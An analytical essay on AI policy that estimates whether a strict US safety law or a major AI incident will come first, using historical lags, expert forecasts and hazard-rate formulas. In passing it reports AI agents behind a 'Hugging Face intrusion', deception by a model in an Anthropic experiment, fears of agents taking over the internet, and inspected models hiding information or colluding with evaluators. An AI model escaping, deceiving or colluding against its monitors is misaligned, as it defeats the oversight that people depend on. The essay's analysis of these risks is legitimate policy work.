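Some AI safety researchers and campaigners think that cars and medicines are the wrong comparison for AI. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster with those technologies because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, possibly with no smaller disaster beforehand. In their view, politicians who understood this would treat AI like a possible war. Supporters of this view prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

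The nuclear record supports the premise better than the conclusion. President Roosevelt listened to physicists' warnings in 1939, but his government responded by building the bomb. The first American law to control atomic energy came in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected each other's disarmament plans that year, and they didn't agree on their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who see a technology as a matter of survival may well try to get it before their rivals do.

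Another objection is that people respond to vivid events, not to arguments, because many of their beliefs are emotional. Altman, for example, had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the Hugging Face intrusion was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its training, and he later said the industry might have to pace development. People who make this objection add that a film or a detailed scenario could have the same effect as a real event. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", though it is hard to say how much it changed his policy.

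In Washington, few of the people who could block a law seem to feel personally threatened. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and Sacks said "this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei thinks cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best comparison for now, and that weaponizable nuclear material may become a better one, perhaps relatively soon. That seems reasonable, but it means the nuclear comparison adds little to the estimated chance of a law in the next year or two.

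### China, lobbying and general-purpose models

American politicians may fear that safety rules would let China take the lead in AI. Even Amodei, who wants a slowdown, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

China, however, already licenses public chatbots. President Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Two days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on the subject. In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military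 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these talks or agreements binds a company. The nuclear licensing law of 1954 is better evidence that a country can regulate a technology despite rivalry, because Congress passed it during a race with the Soviet Union. Rivalry probably obstructs rules that slow development more than rules that require testing.

Lobbying could delay AI rules more than it delayed earlier ones because AI companies have expertise that regulators lack. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that people learn to evaluate frontier models by building them, so each year of progress widens the gap between what companies and outsiders can assess. A regulator may therefore depend on the companies for its standards, much as the FAA came to depend on Boeing employees. But some of the richest companies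 are asking for a law, so lobbying is likely to affect what the law contains more than whether Congress passes one.

General-purpose models are also hard to define in law. A drug company tells the regulator what a medicine is for, and the regulator can test it for that use. A model can write software, give medical advice or help plan an attack, and businesses adapt models to purposes the developer never sees. Sacks says Amodei's plan does not work for "the long tail of small custom models". But a law can regulate a dangerous property instead of a use. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 tested a boiler's strength whatever the boat carried, and tests for Amodei's four dangers would work in a similar way. Such tests take longer to draft than a disclosure rule, so the problem of definition matters somewhat for strict laws but hardly at all for mild ones.

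### Treebeard and Congress

Amodei writes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He compares Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Some legislators agree. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing their own work, because AI was likely to progress faster than government currently acts.

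Those who think Congress can keep up cite the FRONTIER Act, which went from draft to bill in seven weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject, but introducing a bill is easier than passing it. ABC News also recalls how quickly Congress acted in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. In both cases the damage had already begun, and Congress responded largely by spending money, which is usually easier than imposing duties on an industry.

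Fast AI progress matters more for its effect on the rate of incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a major incident has a 5% chance. The law comes first with probability 10/15, or 67%. If better models double the incident rate, that falls to 10/20, or 50%, even though the law is just as likely to pass each year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like those behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, but few major safety laws have passed that quickly without a trigger event.

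### Waiting for a warning shot

In debates about AI, a *warning shot* is a disaster large enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Russell says that the head of one AI company expects governments to take no effective action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considers such a disaster the best case because the alternative is a later, perhaps irreversible catastrophe. The remark is second-hand and anonymous, but NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell said much the same in his own name at a summit in India. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told reporters that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment".

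If the executive is right, a major incident will by definition come before binding standards. Chernobyl is also a discouraging precedent, since the treaty on reactor safety came eight years after the accident.

Some campaigners think that a disaster would not reliably win support for regulation. One imagines an AI that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. Each hospital finds a different explanation, such as a power cut or a faulty update, and by the time investigators identify the AI as the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. On this view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Experts can miss a warning too. The same campaigner says that AI safety researchers had agreed in advance to treat deception by a model as a reason to stop, but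 argued about what it meant when it appeared in an Anthropic experiment.

The two best-known incidents of 2026 fit this account fairly well, since the size of the harm mattered less than whether people could say what had happened and had a response in mind. People still disagree about AI's part in the Minab school strike, and the strike has had little visible effect on AI bills despite its death toll. The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody, but it led to a Senate investigation and helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. OpenAI had named its own models as the cause within about a week of the intrusion's end, and researchers had spent years describing how a model might escape a test.

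Other advocates accept most of this but still plan for disasters. They would keep bills and arguments ready for any moment of unusual attention, whatever causes it. The history of drug and steamboat laws supports this approach. In Cuthbertson's *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (2025), Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, hopes that recording small failures will let society learn "without a need for learning from a Pearl Harbor moment". He also compares AI to aviation five years after the first aeroplane, except that everyone already has one. The United States passed its first aviation safety law eighteen years after that point.

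### Small failures that become normal

Small incidents can also have the opposite effect. In her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term *normalization of deviance* for the way an organisation comes to accept a breach of its safety rules because nothing terrible follows. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By January 1986, engineers who wanted to delay a launch in freezing weather had to prove that it was unsafe, though the burden should have been on managers to show that it was safe. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

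The space shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster were too few to support NASA managers' estimate that the chance of one on the next flight was about 1 in 100,000. Laplace's rule puts it at 1/26, or about 4%. Past releases of AI models are even weaker evidence about the next one, because each new model can do things that the earlier ones could not.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes of this drift in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters, and argue that all four are present in AI companies:

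- **Pressure to produce.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance.** People treat past success as proof of safety.
- **Hidden information.** Divisions within the organisation keep warnings from those who could act on them.
- **Weak oversight.** Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had failed, so the argument explains how companies drift but not how often drift ends in disaster. AI companies also did respond to the Hugging Face intrusion. Besides OpenAI's pause, Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, and the public has heard much less about those. If such incidents become routine, the next one may have less effect on Congress than the first.

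### A first disaster too large to learn from

Learning from disaster also requires surviving the first major one. The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2050 (62% for a major incident, and 5% for one that kills more than a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid) suggest that fewer than one in twelve first major incidents would be that large. This possibility hardly affects the forecast of whether standards or an incident will come first, because moderate and enormous incidents both count. But it matters for policy, because a plan to regulate after the first disaster would fail completely in the worst case.

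### Direction and size of each adjustment

The largest adjustment is for how far AI legislation has already progressed. The base rate of 1.4% a year includes decades in which nobody in Congress was trying to regulate cars or asbestos. Several serious AI bills already exist, so a better reference class is other regulatory efforts at that stage.

Congress took about 18 months to get from the first serious bill, hearing or inquiry to a law on cars, 3 years for the drug amendments of 1962, 5 for the drug act of 1938, 5 for toxic substances, 8 for food additives, 14 for steamboats and 16 for oil spills. The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 never passed. The median of all eight cases is 6.5 years, which implies a passage rate of about 11% a year. People remember successful bills better than failed ones, and adding two more failures would lengthen the median to 11 years and lower the rate to about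 6%.

The other adjustments multiply that rate. They are judgements, not measurements, and they apply to a strict law passed by Congress.

| Difference between AI and past technologies | Direction | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bills already exist | Earlier | From 1.4% a year to between 6% and 11% |
| Dangers discussed in advance | Earlier | Already included in the row above |
| Leading companies ask for rules | Earlier | × 1 to 2 |
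| Few developers | Earlier | × 1 to 1.2 |
| Politicians may feel personally at risk | Earlier | × 1 to 1.5 |
| Competition with China | Later | × 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Lobbying, beyond what past industries did | Later | × 0.8 to 1 |
| General-purpose uses | Later | × 0.8 to 1 |
| Small failures accepted as normal | Later | × 0.8 to 1 |
| Capabilities change faster than Congress acts | Incidents sooner | No change to the law's rate; incident forecasts already assume it |
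| First disaster too large to learn from | Neither | None on which comes first |

The factors multiply to almost exactly 1 if each is set to the geometric mean of the two ends of its range. The arguments about what makes AI special therefore roughly cancel, leaving a rate of about 8% a year. The rate would be about 2% if every uncertain factor were at its lowest and about 36% if every one were at its highest. The factor for company requests has the widest range, and the new Congress will soon provide evidence about it.

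## The probability that standards come first

A strict AI safety law from Congress has roughly a 40% chance of arriving before an AI incident that kills 100 people or does $1 billion in damage. Historical lags alone would suggest about 5%, and expert forecasts alone about 83%, though the experts were asked about a different kind of standard and a larger incident. Outside the United States, the milder standards already exist and no undisputed incident of that size has happened, so those standards came first.

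### Where the formula comes from

Suppose again that a standard arrives at a constant rate *s* and an incident at a constant rate *h*, both per year. On any single day, the chance that the standard arrives is about *s*/365 and the chance of the incident is about *h*/365. The chance of both on the same day is small enough to ignore. On most days nothing happens, and because the rates are constant, the next day starts from exactly the same position. The order therefore depends only on the first day when something does happen. The chance that it is the standard is

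(*s*/365) / (*s*/365 + *h*/365) = *s* / (*s* + *h*).

The 365 cancels, so counting in hours or weeks would give the same result. The odds that standards come first are *s* to *h*. If faster AI progress doubled both rates, the odds would stay the same, but both events would happen sooner.

A deadline needs one more step. The chance that at least one of the two arrives within *T* years is 1 − e^(−(*s* + *h*)*T*). The chance that the standard arrives within *T* years and before the incident is therefore

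*s* / (*s* + *h*) × (1 − e^(−(*s* + *h*)*T*)).

### From 5% to 83%

A calculation based on history starts with a median lag of 30 years, about the median for the thirteen technologies without the slow-acting chemicals. That makes *s* equal to 0.693/30, or 0.023. Metaculus users gave an 80% chance to an incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which makes *h* about 0.26. The probability that the standard comes first is then 0.023/(0.023 + 0.26), or 8%.

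The median for all thirteen technologies was 48 years, which lowers *s* to 0.014 and the probability to 5%. For a product already on sale without a standard, the median was 57 to 70 years, and the probability falls to about 4%.

The Metaculus forecast dates from October 2025. At about the same time, bettors in the play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a similar estimate, a 71% chance by the end of 2030, or about 24% a year. The market's rules counted each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths equaled $1 billion, and required that the incident would not have happened without AI. Bettors gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, no undisputed case has occurred, which is mild evidence that the rate was too high.

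The calculation from expert forecasts takes both rates from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. A 50% chance of a release restriction by the end of 2030, counted from June 2026, makes *s* about 0.15. The panel's figures imply a 15.5% chance of an incident with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2031, which makes *h* about 0.03. The probability that the standard comes first is then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.03), or 83%. Counting from December instead of June raises both rates slightly and hardly changes the result.

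Mixing the inputs shows where the gap comes from:

| | Incident at 3% a year (LEAP) | Incident at 26% a year (Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard at 1.4% a year (history)** | 32% | 5% |
| **Standard at 15% a year (LEAP)** | 83% | 37% |

The odds that the standard comes first are 1 to 18 based on history and 5 to 1 based on the experts' estimates, which is about 90 times higher. The difference in the standard's speed accounts for a factor of 10.5 and the difference in the incident's rate for a factor of 8.5, so each explains about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

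The size of the incident explains only part of that second half. Metaculus users put the larger event, with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, at about 8% a year, so their rate for LEAP's event should be at least that high. 26% is about three times 8%, and 8% is nearly three times 3%. The threshold can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the whole gap. At least a fifth comes from who answered and how they understood the wording.

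### Why 83% is nobody's forecast

The experts' 83% is calculated from the median answers to two separate questions, so it may not match any panel member's view. Suppose a panel has three members. One expects standards at 2% a year and incidents at 3%, another expects both at 15%, and the third expects standards at 30% and incidents at 1%. The median rates are 15% for standards and 3% for incidents, which give an 83% chance that standards come first. But the members' own rates imply chances of 40%, 50% and 97%, and the median of those is 50%. The institute could check whether this happened, because the same people answered both questions.

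A release restriction is also a poor substitute for a general standard. A government could restrict a release under an emergency power without writing a rule for the next model, or set a standard long before it first blocked a release. It is hard to say which error is larger. But the panel's question covered the US, the UK and the EU together, so 15% a year is too high for any one of them alone.

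Assuming constant rates is also a simplification. In the United States, a strict law is probably more likely to pass in 2027, when a new Congress arrives with bills already written, than it was in 2026, though the chance could fall again if the president vetoes one of them. If the chance of a law is concentrated in the next two years and the chance of an incident grows with AI's abilities, a law is more likely to come first than an estimate based on average rates would indicate. It is less likely than that estimate if Congress passes nothing in those two years.

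### Small incidents that speed up a law

The formula also assumes that incidents and laws are independent, but a small incident can speed up a law before a larger one happens.

In May 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop that tried to measure this effect. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that participants gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI. They gave a 30% chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first. If these probabilities are converted to hazard rates, the catastrophe multiplies the policy's rate of arrival by −ln(0.7)/−ln(0.9), or about 3.4. The true multiplier must be larger, because a catastrophe partway through the period would have less time to affect policy. If it came exactly halfway,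 the multiplier would be nearly six.

This evidence is thin. Only five or six people answered each question, and a disaster counted as moderate, whatever the death toll, if it led a head of state or senior minister from one of five major powers to express concern in public. The participants were also too pessimistic about at least one mild measure. They gave a 15% chance that the government would require reports on large training runs by 2026, but President Biden required them by executive order five months later, in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

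Still, 3.4 is a reasonable number to try. Let small incidents arrive at rate *w*, and let the first of them multiply the law's rate by *m*. The chance that the law comes before a major incident is then

*s* / (*s* + *w* + *h*) + *w* / (*s* + *w* + *h*) × *ms* / (*ms* + *h*).

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the law arrives before any incident, small or major. The part after it is the chance that a small incident comes first, multiplied by the chance that the faster law then arrives before a major one.

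For a strict American law, *s* was about 8% a year after adjusting for what is different about AI. For an incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a middling value of *h* is 10% a year, the geometric mean of LEAP's 4% and Metaculus's 26%. Without small incidents, these rates give the law a 44% chance of coming first. If small incidents happen once every two years on average, an invented rate, and the multiplier is 3.4, the chance is 66%. If small incidents instead make people complacent and the multiplier is 0.7, the chance is 38%.

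The multiplier probably depends heavily on the kind of incident. Investigators might never establish whether AI helped someone make a pathogen, and a pandemic would also increase demand for AI in medicine. After a cyberattack, companies may respond mainly by buying AI defences. LEAP's respondents thought that infrastructure errors and cyberattacks were the most likely causes of a major incident, so the warnings that are easiest to imagine in the next few years may not be the ones that most influence Congress.

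### Three years from incident to working law

If the incident comes first, the law may still take years to bind anyone. The eleven historical laws with a clear trigger came a median of 11 months and a mean of 18 months after their triggers. The mean is higher mainly because of the long delay after Seveso.

Companies might then have another 18 months before most duties began, as they would under the SAFE AI Act.

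| Wait from trigger to law | With an 18-month start delay |
|---|---|
| Median of all eleven laws, 11 months | 29 months |
| Mean of all eleven laws, 18 months | 36 months |
| Median since 1950, 22 months | 40 months |

If the waits matched the historical mean, an incident on January 1, 2027 would lead to a law in mid-2028, and its duties would take effect at the start of 2030. This could happen faster because several bills already exist, as one did when the *Moselle* exploded, and because SAFE's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. But the mean excludes accidents that led to no law.

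### How far AI could move in those three years

The most detailed current measure of AI speeding up its own development comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and why. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing AI research.

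If AI progress doubled in speed, a three-year wait for a law would bring as much progress as six years at the old pace. Six years before December 2026 was December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT's release. At the low and high ends of METR's range, the same wait would bring about four and nine years of progress, respectively.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas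 also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve in informal reports. Cotra adds that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's findings. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, they now expect AI to reach the point in 2027 where a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, an incident on 1 January 2027 would lead to working duties about two years after AI had taken over the research those duties were meant to govern.

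The LEAP panel forecast much slower progress in a survey that closed in May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. To meet the definition, an AI must do nearly all non-physical work better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. On this view, a three-year wait after an incident leaves plenty of time.

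But on one shorter-term question, AI came close to the panel's year-end forecast more than seven months early. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

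Benchmarks can still exaggerate what AI does at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, the gap would amount to a delay of only about twenty months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast, and slower growth would matter far more than a fixed delay.

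ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time of METR's time horizons changes by less than 10% however one treats the uncertain human completion times, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports the benchmark trend but doesn't show whether the benchmark resembles office work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

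METR's assessment is more relevant to this disagreement than either horizon, because it concerns a company's actual rate of progress. But it covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The forecasts based on the assessment have also been unstable. Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model-based forecast put the chance of the acceleration they now infer below 4%. After changing so much in so little time, their forecasts could move back. Even so, waiting for a major incident before legislating looks like a poor way to govern systems that may arrive in 2027 or 2028, and the better argument for waiting is that those dates are wrong.

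### The grid, filled in

The probabilities for the world and the United States differ so much that they need separate grids. The first grid, for the world, counts a standard set by any national government or by the EU.

| Anywhere in the world | Any death | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1:** disclose, or follow one's own plan | Incident first (settled) | Standard first (settled) | Standard first (settled) |
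| **Level 2:** meet requirements set by government | Incident first (settled) | Standard first (settled) | Standard first (settled) |
| **Level 3:** approval before release, or a standing power to block | Incident first (settled) | Standard first if the EU can block an initial release; otherwise 35% to 80% | Standard first if the EU can block an initial release; otherwise 65% to 85% |

The left-hand column is settled because a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, before any of these rules existed. That car did not use frontier AI. The deaths most likely to be the first caused by frontier AI are those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, although causation has not been proven. Both died before the EU's duties began in August 2025 but after China began licensing public chatbots. Counting that licensing as a safety standard might therefore reverse the whole column for frontier AI.

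The other two columns leave out the Minab school strike, because it is doubtful that AI drove it and unclear whether frontier AI was involved. If the strike were counted, an incident would come first at level 3, unless China's system counts as a standard. At levels 1 and 2 the standard would still come first, but only narrowly. When the missile hit, the EU's duties had applied for almost seven months and South Korea's law for five weeks, but companies did not yet face fines under either.

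If the EU cannot block an initial release, the level 3 percentages come from comparing LEAP's 15% annual chance of a release restriction with the range of incident rates. They are probably better described as the chance that some government will show it can block an initial release by blocking one.

The next grid counts only a law passed by Congress, and every cell outside the left-hand column is still open.

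| United States, federal law | Any death | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 50 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1:** disclose, or follow one's own plan | Incident first (settled) | 55% (30% to 75%) | 70% (60% to 80%) |
| **Level 2:** meet requirements set by government | Incident first (settled) | 45% (25% to 65%) | 60% (50% to 75%) |
| **Level 3:** approval before release, or a standing power to block | Incident first (settled) | 40% (20% to 60%) | 55% (45% to 65%) |

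These figures use yearly rates of 12%, 8% and 6% for levels 1, 2 and 3. Only the 8% comes from the earlier calculation. A disclosure law should be easier to pass, as it was after Bhopal, but probably not several times easier now, because most of the serious bills go further and some Republicans want no binding rules at all. The level 3 rate is only slightly below the level 2 rate because the leading bills would all let the government block a model, although negotiators could remove that power. The incident rates are 10% a year for the middle column and 5% for the right-hand one. The ranges in brackets come from the lowest and highest forecasts.

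The ranges leave out uncertainty about Congress, which is at least as large. The rate for a strict law could be as low as 2% or as high as 36%, which would make the central cell 17% or 78%. The incident forecasts also cover all kinds of AI, so if frontier models cause only some of those incidents, every open cell should be somewhat higher.

It is also quite likely that neither the law nor the incident will arrive within five years. For the central cell, the deadline formula gives a 26% chance that the law arrives first by late 2031 and a 33% chance that the incident does, which leaves a 41% chance of neither.

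### No direct forecast of the order

There seems to be no published forecast of which will come first. The closest is Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), which asks whether the policy response to such a disaster would be insufficient. Its 22 forecasters put the chance at 69%. They were thus fairly pessimistic about learning even from an enormous disaster, but their answers depend heavily on what each considers sufficient.

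A question asking forecasters directly which comes first would be easy to write. It would specify the government, the level of the standard, the size of the incident and the body that decides whether AI caused it. The possible answers would be standard first, incident first, or neither by a given date. Each forecaster would then have to combine their estimates of the two rates and the link between them. Nobody else can do this reliably from separate median forecasts for standards and incidents.

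### Rules that a forecast would trigger

A law that let regulators act on forecasts might also change whether standards or major incidents come first. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor build AI "evaluators" and give them read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company carried on as planned. Development would pause if an estimate was high enough. It could resume after a human audit, once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

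Most existing proposals tie safeguards to what a model can already do. Abaluck objects that this may be too late, since a model may cross a dangerous threshold in an ability nobody has tested. A forecast of the risk can rise earlier, but it has to be as precise as a betting contract. Abaluck's example supposes that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without certain biological safeguards. Evaluators estimate the chance that, given this release, an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

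A law could require developers to get authorisation for training runs and releases above a set level of forecast risk. Its main attraction is that the regulator would not need a disaster to justify acting. Congress would vote once, and later decisions would take days or weeks instead of the three years calculated above. Legislators who disagree about the danger might also accept this more easily than a fixed limit, because those who think the risk is small would expect the requirement never to apply. But Congress would still have to pass the first law, which would be a level 3 standard and would face the same opposition as the others.

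It also requires forecasts reliable enough to be given that much power. Abaluck finds that the best language models now predict about as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, and suggests using superforecasters too until the models match them. Evaluators would see inside information that human forecasters lack, which should help. Regulators could test the evaluators on frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security failures, but good results would be only indirect evidence that they can forecast a disaster that has never happened. Companies might hide information, so Abaluck proposes penalties that include criminal liability. The models under inspection might also hide information or collude with the evaluators. Using several evaluators of different origins, without telling companies which ones, would reduce the risk of collusion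 but not remove it.

The hardest choice is the threshold. Abaluck mostly leaves it open, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. The agency would also have to decide how to combine risks. Abaluck suggests that it might use the largest single risk as the headline figure, but four independent dangers at 3% each would then appear as 3%, although the chance of at least one is about 11%. Forecasters also disagree so much at present that the result would depend on whose forecasts the agency used. If the law paused development whenever the yearly chance of an incident with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage exceeded 5%, development would stop today under the Metaculus forecasts but not under those of the LEAP experts.
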